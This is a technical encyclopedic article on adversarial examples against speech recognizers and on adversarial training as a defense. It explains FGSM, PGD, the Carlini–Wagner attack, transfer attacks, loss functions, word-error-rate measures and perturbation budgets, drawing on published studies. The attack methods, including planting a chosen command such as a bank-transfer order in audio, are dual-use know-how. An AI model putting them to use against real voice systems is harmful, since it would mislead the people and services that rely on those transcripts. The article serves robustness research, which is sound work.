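# Adversarial Training of Automatic Speech Recognition Models

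## Speech recognizers, word error rate and adversarial audio

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. Dictation software, captions and voice assistants use models called recognizers to do this, and today these are almost always neural networks. Like other neural networks, recognizers are vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their input. Someone who can work out how a recognizer's output depends on each part of its input can add faint, precisely shaped noise to a recording and change the transcript, sometimes into a sentence that nobody spoke. The most direct remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate such noise while they train the recognizer, add it to the training audio, and train the model to output the correct transcript anyway.

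### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers. At 16 kHz, the usual sampling rate for speech, one second of sound gives 16,000 of them. Most recognizers first convert this list into spectral features, which measure how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over a short stretch of time. OpenAI's Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022), is typical. It slides a window of 25 milliseconds (400 samples) along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds. Each position yields a frame of 80 numbers, one per band on the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. Ten seconds of speech become about 1,000 frames. An encoder, in Whisper's case a stack of Transformer layers, turns the frames into vectors that also carry information about the surrounding sound, and a final component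 turns the vectors into text.

Some recognizers don't use hand-designed features. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) feeds raw audio samples into seven convolutional layers, which learn their own features and output one vector about every 20 milliseconds.

The steps from audio samples to a recognizer's output are differentiable, or engineers can make them so. Training uses the resulting gradients to adjust the model's parameters, while an attacker holds the parameters fixed and uses gradients to adjust the samples. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) had to rework one recognizer's feature extraction before gradients could reach the waveform.

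### Three families of recognizer

The awkward part of speech recognition is aligning the audio with the text. Ten seconds of audio contains hundreds of frames and perhaps two dozen words, and the training data do not include labels matching frames to letters.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) models assign each frame a probability for every character and for a special "blank". The software produces a transcript by merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks, so the frame sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". The CTC loss depends on the total probability of all frame sequences that collapse to the correct transcript. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes Baidu's CTC model of the same name, which passes a spectrogram through convolutional and recurrent layers. At each time step, the English version chooses among 26 letters, a space,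 an apostrophe and the blank. Another CTC model, wav2vec 2.0, has an encoder that first learns from unlabelled speech by picking out the correct representation of a masked stretch from among distractors. Developers then add a single linear output layer and train the model with CTC on transcribed speech.

An attention encoder-decoder has a second network, the decoder, which outputs the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It predicts each token from the whole encoded recording and the earlier tokens. Whisper is the best-known example; OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. In *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022) explain that the main difference from CTC is that an attention decoder can learn which words tend to follow which. A CTC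 model cannot learn this because it treats its outputs at different frames as independent given the audio.

Hybrid recognizers are the oldest of the three. A neural network scores each frame against the states of a hidden Markov model, which represent small units of sound. A separate decoder then combines those scores with a pronunciation dictionary and a language model to search for the most likely word sequence. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) attacked and defended a hybrid system that pairs a Conformer (a Transformer with added convolution layers) with a decoder from the K2 toolkit. Gradients can flow through the entire system.

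A speech recognizer's encoder and output method can be chosen separately. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) pairs the same kind of wav2vec 2.0 encoder with a plain CTC layer in one model and a Transformer decoder in another, so a finding about "wav2vec 2.0" may depend on the output method used with it.

All these designs except the hybrid remain common among open models. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), with figures up to March 2026, counted 32 open recognizers with Transformer decoders, 26 with CTC, 12 with a large language model as decoder and 8 with transducers, a relative of CTC that also takes account of the text so far. A few models were counted twice. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 no longer lead. The top entry averaged 5.42% word errors on short English recordings, compared with 7.44% for Whisper Large v3, and the best model with a self-supervised encoder such as wav2vec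 2.0 ranked 53rd. Robustness research has been slower to adopt newer models. In October 2026, *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) still ran its experiments on two Whisper models, wav2vec 2.0 and another encoder model, MMS-1B.

### Word error rate and LibriSpeech

Word error rate (WER) compares a recognizer's output with a reference transcript. It counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words in the cheapest way of turning one into the other and divides by the length of the reference:

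WER = (S + D + I) / N

A lower WER is better. WER can exceed 100% because an output can contain any number of extra words; it reached 485.7% in one of the attacks by Żelasko and colleagues. Writing "Mister" for "Mr" also counts as an error unless the evaluator first converts both texts to a common form. Radford and colleagues found that this normalization alone reduced WER by up to half on several datasets. Small differences in WER between papers may therefore come from text processing.

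LibriSpeech is the standard benchmark for speech recognizers. OpenSLR describes it as about 1,000 hours of read English from LibriVox audiobooks. Its main test set, test-clean, has 2,620 segments, which *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) puts at about five hours of speech. A second set, test-other, is noisier. In 2015, DeepSpeech 2 had a word error rate of 5.3% on test-clean, slightly lower than the 5.8% its developers measured for human transcribers. The best wav2vec 2.0 model reached 1.8% in 2020, and by 2021 the record was 1.4%.

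Such figures probably make the models look more accurate than they are. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, found that the highest-scoring open recognizers sometimes reproduce a benchmark's reference text even where the audio contradicts it or where the researchers had silenced the word. Most of that evidence concerns recordings from the European Parliament, but an error rate on any public test set is more useful as a baseline for the same model under attack than as a prediction of how the model would handle a phone call. Sample size is also a limit, because strong attacks are slow to compute. Żelasko and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues both evaluated on only the first 100 utterances of test-clean for this reason.

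### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The alteration is called the perturbation, and the limit on its size is the perturbation budget. For audio, the limit may be a maximum change to any one sample or a minimum signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the level of the speech relative to the added noise. Nafez and colleagues, for instance, kept the speech at least 27 decibels above the perturbation.

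An attacker may want the recognizer to output a particular sentence (a targeted attack) or only to get the transcript wrong (an untargeted attack). Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, considered untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting because making a recognizer misspell one word does little for an adversary. They counted a targeted attack as successful only if the output matched the chosen phrase exactly, and they succeeded every time against an implementation of DeepSpeech. Their dismissal of untargeted attacks seems less convincing when the attacker can ruin whole transcripts, which may be harmful enough to matter for a captioning or medical dictation service. Nafez and colleagues study only untargeted attacks.

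The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for images. Let x be the recording, y the correct transcript and L the loss used in training, which is high when the model finds y improbable. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every sample, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every sample by the same amount ε:

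x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the chosen sentence t in place of y and steps the other way, to make t more probable:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both forms. (Żelasko and colleagues print a plus sign in their targeted formulas, although their text describes a step that lowers the loss. The minus is right.)

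One crude step can change the output a lot because the input has so many dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues reason from a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. The total therefore grows with n even when ε is tiny, and ten seconds of speech sampled at 16 kHz has 160,000 inputs. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its contributions cancel out on average.

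Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for training and testing. Starting from x₀ = x or from a random point nearby, the attacker computes

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

where α is a smaller step and Π, the projection, brings the result back inside the budget. (The targeted version again swaps y for t and plus for minus.) Suppose ε is 10 and α is 2. A sample with the original value 250 may end anywhere between 240 and 260; it moves by 2 at each step, and a step that would carry it to 262 leaves it at 260. PGD-K means K such steps, and FGSM is the case of a single step with α equal to ε. Joshi and colleagues set α to a fifth of ε, so that in PGD-7 a sample can reach the edge of its range in five steps and still has two left in which to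 turn back.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They concluded that a model that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that uses gradients alone. Their evidence comes from two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, where the output is one of ten labels. Speech recognizers output a sequence, so researchers need to test separately whether a few steps of PGD come close to the worst case for them.

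### Three error rates for one attack

Researchers report up to three WERs when they evaluate attacks on a recognizer, because the output can be compared with both the true transcript and the attacker's target sentence. Clean WER compares the output with the true transcript when there is no attack, and shows how much a defense reduces accuracy in ordinary use. Ground-truth WER compares the output under attack with the true transcript, and a good defense keeps it low. Target WER compares the output under attack with the attacker's sentence, and a good defense keeps it high.

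Joshi and colleagues illustrate the three with a speaker who says "This is the human ASR output" and an attacker who wants the recognizer to output a bank-transfer order instead. They give the sentences but not the word error rates, which are easy to calculate.

| Measure | Reference | Recognizer's output | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean WER | This is the human ASR output | Thus is the real ASR output | 2 substitutions, 6 words | 33% |
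| Ground-truth WER | This is the human ASR output | Transfer a sand from my account | 6 substitutions, 6 words | 100% |
| Target WER | Transfer $1000 from my account | Transfer a sand from my account | 1 substitution and 1 insertion, 5 words | 40% |

The attack erased the original sentence and produced most of the target sentence, but not the sum of money. On sentences this short, WER is sensitive to small changes in wording. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the attacked output as "Transfer is sand from my account", and because "is" matches the second word of the true sentence, the ground-truth WER drops to 83%. Writing the sum as "one thousand dollars" would raise the target WER from 40% to 43%.

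An attack can also raise ground-truth WER to nearly 100% without lowering target WER much. Żelasko and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD-7 attacks, with a target sentence in the loss, against DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer encoder-decoder from the Espresso toolkit. PGD-7 with a maximum change of 0.01 per sample raised DeepSpeech 2's ground-truth WER from 10.9% on clean audio to 97.5%, but the target WER stayed close to 100%. The transcripts contained almost nothing of either the true sentence or the attacker's, so the targeted attack was in effect a denial of service. A longer and more carefully tuned attack on the same model lowered the target WER to 5.1%, with ground-truth WER at 102.4%, which shows that the PGD-7 attack had been too weak to plant the sentence. Joshi and colleagues likewise got much lower target WERs from their hybrid recognizer when they increased the number of steps from 7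 to 500.

The same gap complicates claims that a defense works. A defense that raises target WER from 5% to 100% keeps the recognizer from transcribing the planted command, but the user may still get a useless transcript.

### What the attacker knows

The attacks above are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Anyone can do this with a public model such as Whisper. A company's private recognizer does not offer this access, so the attacker can instead use a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on an available model (the surrogate) and playing the resulting audio to the private one (the target). *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) states the strict version, in which the attacker never uses the target model while constructing the audio.

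How well perturbations transfer seems to depend on how closely the two models are related. Żelasko and colleagues found little transfer between their two very different recognizers. Their strongest attack computed on DeepSpeech 2 raised Espresso's ground-truth WER from 4.4% to 17.9%. Perturbations computed on Espresso raised DeepSpeech 2's ground-truth WER to 81.2%, but they were much louder, which may explain the higher WER. In both directions the target WER stayed near 100%, so the recognizers output almost none of the attacker's chosen text. Nafez and colleagues studied private models that an organization has fine-tuned from a public one. Untargeted perturbations computed on the public model raised the private models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%, so keeping the fine-tuned parameters secret gave almost no protection.

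Attacks also differ in whether they are adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs them to take the defense into account. If a developer places a noise-removing network in front of the recognizer, an adaptive white-box attacker computes gradients through both networks. Joshi and colleagues evaluated all their defenses this way, reasoning that it exposes the weakest point. Żelasko and colleagues also used non-adaptive attacks in some of their tests, giving the attacker the recognizer's gradients but withholding those of the network that cleaned the audio. One adversary in *TransferBreaker* is adaptive but lacks white-box access. It knows the defender's training procedure and the public base model but has no access to the final parameters or the training data, so it trains a surrogate by the same procedure on other data.

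### Three meanings of "adversarial training"

In its first sense, the one that concerns robustness to attack, adversarial training means training on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a problem with two layers:

minimize over θ the average of ( maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner part searches within the perturbation budget for the change δ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on that altered input, keeping the correct label y. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so FGSM or PGD approximates it. Goodfellow and colleagues made the method practical by using FGSM, which requires one gradient per example. In their experiments on small images of handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on inputs with added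 random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of such examples.

Speech researchers also use "adversarial training" to mean training an encoder to hide information. A small classifier is trained to identify the speaker or the type of background noise from the encoder's internal vectors, while the encoder is trained to make the classifier fail. The aim is a recognizer that works equally well across speakers or noise conditions. This method doesn't involve searching for harmful changes to the audio, so its success is not evidence that the recognizer can resist an attacker.

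The remaining sense of "adversarial training" comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data, a discriminator learns to tell it from real data, and each improves by training against the other. Many vocoders, which synthesize a waveform from spectral features, are trained this way. Żelasko and colleagues use the term both for training on adversarial perturbations, which they decided against, and for the generator-discriminator training of the vocoder they chose as a defense.

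## Attacking a whole transcript: CTC, attention and hybrid losses

White-box attacks and adversarial training both use the gradient of a loss. An image classifier's loss depends on the probability of one label, but a speech recognizer outputs a sentence, so its loss has to score a whole sequence. CTC, attention and hybrid models each do this differently, which affects how much computation an attack takes and how loud the perturbation has to be.

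### Why a sentence is harder to force than a label

Mądry and colleagues experimented on image classifiers with ten possible outputs. A targeted attack on a speech recognizer has to make it output one particular string, and there are about 200 trillion possible ten-character strings, counting only letters and spaces.

One gradient step is usually enough to cause errors in a transcript but not to make the model output a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner measured DeepSpeech's loss on a target sentence as they moved a recording along the FGSM direction. The loss dropped quickly at first, then levelled off before reaching the value (about 10) below which the model output the target. They attribute this to the feature extraction and the many recurrent steps, which make the model far from linear. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that one step works on images because the models are close to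 linear therefore doesn't carry over to targeted attacks on speech, although FGSM did produce untargeted errors.

Longer targets are harder to produce, but only slightly when the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each recording. On DeepSpeech, each extra character required about 0.1 decibels more noise. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) reports that all targets within 10% of the original transcript's length succeeded on both an English and a German model. With targets 50% longer than the original, 97.5% succeeded before the attacker tried to hide the noise. Making a model output nothing takes less noise than making it output a chosen phrase, and Carlini and Wagner could do this to DeepSpeech with a perturbation more than 45 decibels below the speech.

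### The CTC loss as a sum over alignments

An alignment is any one of the frame sequences of characters and blanks that collapse to a given sentence. Write pᵢ(k) for the probability of symbol k at frame i. The probability of an alignment π is the product of its frame probabilities, and the probability of the sentence t is the sum over all its alignments:

P(t | x) = Σ over π of p₁(π₁) · p₂(π₂) · … · p_N(π_N)

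The CTC loss is −log P(t | x).

Suppose the target is "ab" and the recording has three frames. The model gives a, b and the blank probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 at frame 1, then 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 at frame 2, then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 at frame 3. Five alignments collapse to "ab":

| Alignment | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
| a, b, b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
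| a, blank, b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.144 |
| blank, a, b | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.054 |
| a, b, blank | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.054 |

They add up to 0.468, so the loss is −ln 0.468, or about 0.76. An attacker who lowers this loss doesn't have to decide where in the recording each letter should go, because the gradient raises the probability of all five alignments at once, and favors the likelier ones. The number of alignments grows so fast that one second of audio at DeepSpeech's 50 frames per second has about four quadrillion for a ten-letter target without doubled letters. Dynamic programming still computes the sum of their probabilities efficiently, which makes CTC practical for training and attacks.

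The example also shows that an attack can produce the target transcript while the loss is still well above zero. A greedy decoder, which takes the most likely symbol at each frame, reads a, blank, b and outputs "ab", so the attack has already succeeded. Following the loss gradient would still change the input further.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation δ that makes the model output the target. The condition "the output equals t" is either true or false and has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with the CTC loss:

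minimize over δ: ‖δ‖² + c · L(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ

The first term penalizes the perturbation's energy, the second pushes the model towards the target, and the constant c sets the balance between them. PGD keeps its limit fixed, but here the attacker lowers the limit τ each time the search succeeds and continues until the search finds no solution.

They tested the attack on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice dataset, with ten incorrect target sentences for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The average distortion was −31 decibels, which here means that the perturbation's peak amplitude was about 1/35 of the recording's. The middle 95% of cases ranged from −45 to −15 decibels, so some perturbations were much louder than average. Generating one example took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card (GPU), but only a few minutes per example when ten were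 computed at once.

Their refinement deals with the wasted effort in the "ab" example. If the model already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the CTC loss still rewards making the A more like an A, when only the X needs to change. So they first ran the attack with the CTC loss and read off the alignment π that it had produced. They then held that alignment fixed and minimized a loss that becomes zero at each frame as soon as the wanted symbol is ahead:

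Σ over i of max( highest score of any other symbol at frame i − score of πᵢ at frame i, 0 )

(Carlini and Wagner print the two scores in the opposite order, but their explanation requires this one.) In the example above, this loss is already zero with the alignment a, blank, b. Carlini and Wagner also gave each character its own constant c, because some characters are harder to force than others and a single constant has to be large enough for the hardest.

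The average distortion fell from −31 to −38 decibels, but the quieter examples were only sure to work against greedy decoding. A beam search scores each sentence by adding up several of its alignments, so a target that scores narrowly highest on one alignment can have a lower total than another sentence. With beam search, the transcripts often moved towards the target without matching it. The plain-loss version of the attack is still a standard test of defenses, for example in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026).

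### Attention decoders predict one token at a time

An attention model has no frame-by-frame alignment to sum over or hold fixed. Its cross-entropy loss adds up the decoder's log-probabilities for the tokens of the sentence, with a minus sign:

L(x, t) = −Σ over i of log p( tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x )

During training, developers feed the decoder the correct earlier tokens, even when it would have predicted different ones. An attacker computes the loss the same way, using the target sentence, so the decoder receives "OK Google, browse to" when it predicts the next word. When the recognizer later transcribes the altered audio, the decoder receives its own earlier predictions instead.

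This gap matters most at the start. Suppose a target has ten tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.99. The average loss is only 0.17, which looks close to success. But if another first token has a probability of 0.5, the decoder will probably write that one, and every later prediction will then build on the wrong token. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) found that the usual Carlini and Wagner attack worked poorly on Whisper and that the first token was particularly hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which attacks 13 models from four families, still gives Whisper's first token extra weight.

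In other respects the attack needed little change. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked Google's Lingvo recognizer, an attention model with recurrent layers. They replaced the CTC loss with cross-entropy and kept the gradually shrinking limit on the perturbation. The search took 1,000 iterations, followed by 4,000 more to hide the noise beneath the speech. All 1,000 attacks produced the exact target sentence, while Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unmodified recordings without error. Qin and colleagues chose targets about as long as the original transcripts because they considered turning ten words into twenty unrealistic and too difficult.

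### Hybrid recognizers and competing sentences

The hybrid model that Joshi and colleagues attacked uses a loss based on maximum mutual information (MMI), which compares the target with everything else the model could have heard. In the notation of *PyChain* (2020), a software toolkit for training such models, X is the sequence of audio frames and W the transcript. With a minus sign to make it a loss, the formula is:

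L = −log [ P(X | W) P(W) / Σ over all W′ of P(X | W′) P(W′) ]

The numerator measures how well W fits the audio, weighted by how likely W is as language. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every possible transcript. Listing every word sequence would be impossible, so *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI* introduced a "lattice-free" version, which uses one graph of speech sounds with a simple model of which sounds follow which. An attacker sets W to the target sentence. A perturbation that makes the target fit the audio better achieves nothing if it improves the true sentence's fit by the same factor.

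Attacks on hybrid models can also avoid the sequence loss. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi, then the most widely used research toolkit for hybrid recognition. They first computed the best alignment between the target sentence and the recording, which assigned each frame a sound to imitate. The attack then only had to change one label per frame. It succeeded in up to 98% of cases and took under two minutes on a desktop processor for ten seconds of audio. Carlini and Wagner's refinement also uses a fixed alignment, but finding it required a full CTC attack first.

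### Attack cost by architecture

Comparing these studies directly would be misleading because they differ in data, hardware and stopping rules. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran the same attacks on seven recognizers, nearly all trained on the full LibriSpeech training set. Their Carlini and Wagner attack used 5,000 iterations on 100 test recordings. Each CTC model in the first four rows below is the corresponding attention model without its decoder. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

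| Recognizer | Clean WER | Target WER | Exact successes | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 5.0% | 17.0% | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 4.6% | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, attention | 4.1% | 0% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 0% | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours of transcribed speech | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 35 dB |
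| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 0% | 100% | 32 dB |

The SNR column is the most informative, because an attacker who can keep adding noise will nearly always succeed eventually. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) therefore uses the SNR that the attack needed, rather than its success rate, as its main measure of a defense. By that measure, attention models were harder to attack than CTC models, by 9 decibels with an LSTM encoder and 3 with a Transformer. The encoder mattered more, since replacing the LSTM with the newer Transformer let the attacker succeed with noise 17 to 23 decibels quieter.

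Untargeted PGD with 100 steps gave the opposite result for the encoders, with Transformers resisting the attack better than LSTMs. Olivier and Raj say the inconsistency is hard to explain. They suspect that attention models' advantage comes from their greater depth, which can make gradients less useful to an attacker without making the model more robust. If they are right, a better attack would remove much of that advantage.

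In Olivier and Raj's Whisper experiments, an untargeted attack of 200 steps on the medium-sized model took two minutes per recording on an A100, a data-center GPU. A targeted attack, which aims for a chosen sentence, took about 25 minutes for 2,000 steps, so they ran it on only 17 recordings. It produced the exact target in 76% to 100% of cases on the English-only models and 53% to 82% on the multilingual ones, which also needed louder noise. With 17 recordings, each success changes the rate by about six points. Olivier and Raj state that they counted an attack only if its SNR was above 30 decibels, but they report average SNRs as low as 26.6, so the success rates for the larger multilingual models may not follow this rule. Attacks that must work through a loudspeaker are even slower. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), 10,000 iterations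 took just over two days on one GPU.

Attention models look much weaker when the attacker has to prepare a single perturbation for all recordings. Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, trained four seconds of noise to make a recognizer output "thank you" whatever the speaker said. They compared an attention model, a transducer and a CTC model with similar encoders and did not try to keep the noise quiet. On the LibriSpeech test-clean recordings, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time against the attention model, 1.9% against the transducer and never against the CTC model. The attention weights show that the decoder attended only to the first few seconds, where it output "thank you" and ended the sentence. A CTC model has to give an output for every frame, so the clean speech after the noise still produced letters.

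Even on the attention model, target length mattered far more here than with noise made for each recording. When Lu and colleagues placed the noise before the speech, the target "to be or not to be" succeeded 67% of the time. Adding "that is the question" to the target lowered the success rate to 1.6%.

Despite its resistance, the CTC model produced unusable transcripts when Lu and colleagues trained universal noise only to cause errors. Its WER on test-clean rose to 106%, compared with 76% for the attention model. Which design is more robust depends on whether the attacker wants to produce a chosen sentence or only cause errors, and on whether the attacker has time to tailor the noise to the recording.

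### How a decoder's expectations help or hinder

Adding a language model to the decoder can help a targeted attack succeed, although one might expect it to make the recognizer reject the attacker's sentence. The most direct test is in *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022), which ran the same targeted adversarial examples through nine recognizers with self-supervised encoders, with and without a language model that scores short word sequences. The language model lowered every recognizer's clean WER, but it also increased by 8 to 17 percentage points the share of the attacker's words that appeared in the transcript. For the largest recognizer, that share rose from 64% to 81%.

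Their explanation is that the targets were ordinary English sentences from LibriSpeech, so where the attack left a small mistake, the language model corrected it in the attacker's favour. The language model would presumably help less with a nonsensical or very unusual target. Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Noise for their attention model had to be about 12 decibels louder for "carpe diem" than for "thank you", and the attack still succeeded slightly less often.

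An attacker can also use a language model outside the recognizer. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on live speech, where the attacker must generate noise before hearing the words it will cover. The system transcribes the first seconds, uses the language model Llama 3 8B to predict how the sentence continues, and feeds the sound and text to a network that generates noise for a three-second window. The attack is untargeted, and the recognizer is wav2vec 2.0 with CTC. After one second of listening and with no delay, the attack raised WER from 2.1% to 35.6% at an SNR of 20 decibels. The same network without text reached 15.2%.

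It is less clear that the improvement came from predicting the next words. When Xie and colleagues replaced the guess with the recognizer's own transcript of the window under attack, WER reached only 23.5%, so the actual transcript helped less than the guess. They conclude that the text need not match what the speaker says next. With a half-second delay, the system with text did worse than the one without it, at 16.3% against 19.6%. Ordinary PGD with access to the whole recording reached only 17.0% in the no-delay setting, which suggests that Xie and colleagues did not run it at full strength.

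Noise that the system had learned to make for CTC models left the small Whisper model within about 1.5 points of its clean WER of 4%. Xie and colleagues conjecture that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override a corrupted sound. They also point to Whisper's different input features and much larger training set, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. Context may well protect a decoder from noise made for another model, but it gives much less protection when the attacker computes the noise on the decoder itself, as the white-box attacks on Whisper show.

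### What a training loop can afford

An attack used to test a defense may take an hour per recording, but adversarial training has to attack every recording in every pass through the data. LibriSpeech's training set has 281,241 utterances. At the two minutes per recording that an untargeted attack on Whisper medium took, a single pass would take one A100 more than a year. At 25 minutes per recording, it would take more than 13 years. Batching recordings would shorten this, but ordinary training of the hybrid recognizer in Joshi and colleagues' experiments already took 20 passes.

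Developers therefore use short attacks. Each step of PGD takes about as long as an ordinary training update, so training with PGD-7 takes roughly eight times as long as normal training, and PGD-500 would take about 500 times as long. Joshi and colleagues used PGD-7 when they fine-tuned their recognizer. To train a separate noise-removing network, they generated a fixed set of attacks with up to 200 steps in advance, because generating them during training could have taken months.

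With a maximum change of 0.01 per sample, seven-step PGD (PGD-7) raised the undefended hybrid model's ground-truth WER from 4.5% to 63.6%. Training on such examples therefore exposes a model to perturbations that ruin transcripts, but rarely to ones that make it output the attacker's chosen sentence. With one or seven steps, the undefended model's target WER stayed above 90% at every strength Joshi and colleagues tried, even when the noise was very loud. With 500 steps, it fell to 40.7% at a maximum change of 0.01 and to 16.5% at 0.1. A defended recognizer whose target WER stays above 90% under PGD-7 has therefore done no better than an undefended one.

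## How much the attacker may change the audio

A word error rate under attack means little without the perturbation budget, since enough noise would make speech unintelligible to people too. Papers state their budgets on several scales and seldom convert between them. The conversions are easy, and they show that some budgets that look tiny allow noise anyone would hear.

### Norms and decibels

Audio software usually represents each sample as a number between −1 and 1. Let xᵢ be a sample of the recording and δᵢ the attacker's change to it. Two norms are in common use:

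L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max over i of |δᵢ|

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √( Σ δᵢ² )

An L∞ limit caps the change to each sample separately. An L2 limit caps the total energy of the noise, so the attacker can concentrate the noise in part of the recording. With an L2 limit of 0.4, an attacker can change all 160,000 samples of a ten-second recording by 0.001 each, or change only the 1,600 samples in one tenth of a second by 0.01 each. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, chose L2 because it allows such localized changes. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which perturbs recordings to protect them from speech-synthesis systems, also uses L2, citing earlier work in which it matched human perception better than the other Lp norms.

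The signal-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the noise with that of the speech:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ² )

Raising the SNR by 20 dB reduces the noise to a tenth of its amplitude. For any one recording, setting a minimum SNR is the same as setting a maximum L2 norm for the noise, but a fixed minimum SNR allows louder noise in louder recordings.

Overall SNR can hide noise in the pauses, because the loud parts of the speech dominate the sum. Segmental SNR corrects for this. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, cut the recording into K segments of 16 milliseconds (256 samples), compute an SNR for each, and average the results in decibels:

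Segmental SNR = (1/K) · Σ over segments of 10 · log₁₀( speech energy in the segment / noise energy in the segment )

This measure gives a pause as much weight as a vowel of the same length. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that it correlated with listeners' ratings, although music scored higher than speech when the distortion sounded about the same.

The −31 dB that Carlini and Wagner reported for their attack on DeepSpeech is not an SNR but a comparison of peak amplitudes:

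Peak-loudness difference = 20 · log₁₀( max |δᵢ| ) − 20 · log₁₀( max |xᵢ| )

A more negative value means quieter noise. They borrowed the convention from work on images and acknowledged that it might not measure distortion perfectly.

### One utterance on every scale

The table shows what each L∞ limit allows if the attacker changes every sample by the maximum. It assumes a ten-second reference utterance at 16 kHz, with a root-mean-square (RMS) level (the square root of the average squared sample) of 0.05 and a loudest sample of 0.5. The second column gives the same limit for 16-bit audio, where samples are whole numbers up to about 32,768, because several papers state their limits that way.

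| L∞ limit | In 16-bit units | L2 norm | SNR | Peak-loudness difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3 | 0.04 | 54 dB | −74 dB |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.4 | 34 dB | −54 dB |
| 0.0022 | 73 | 0.9 | 27 dB | −47 dB |
| 0.01 | 328 | 4 | 14 dB | −34 dB |
| 0.1 | 3,277 | 40 | −6 dB | −14 dB |

FGSM moves almost every sample by the full amount, so these SNRs describe its noise closely. PGD leaves some samples short of the limit, so its noise is somewhat quieter. Even so, the noise can be clearly audible at a limit of 0.01, where seven steps of PGD ruined most of the hybrid recognizer's transcripts. At 0.1, the noise can have four times the power of the speech. People might also misunderstand speech under those conditions, so a recognizer's failure does not necessarily show a weakness specific to machines.

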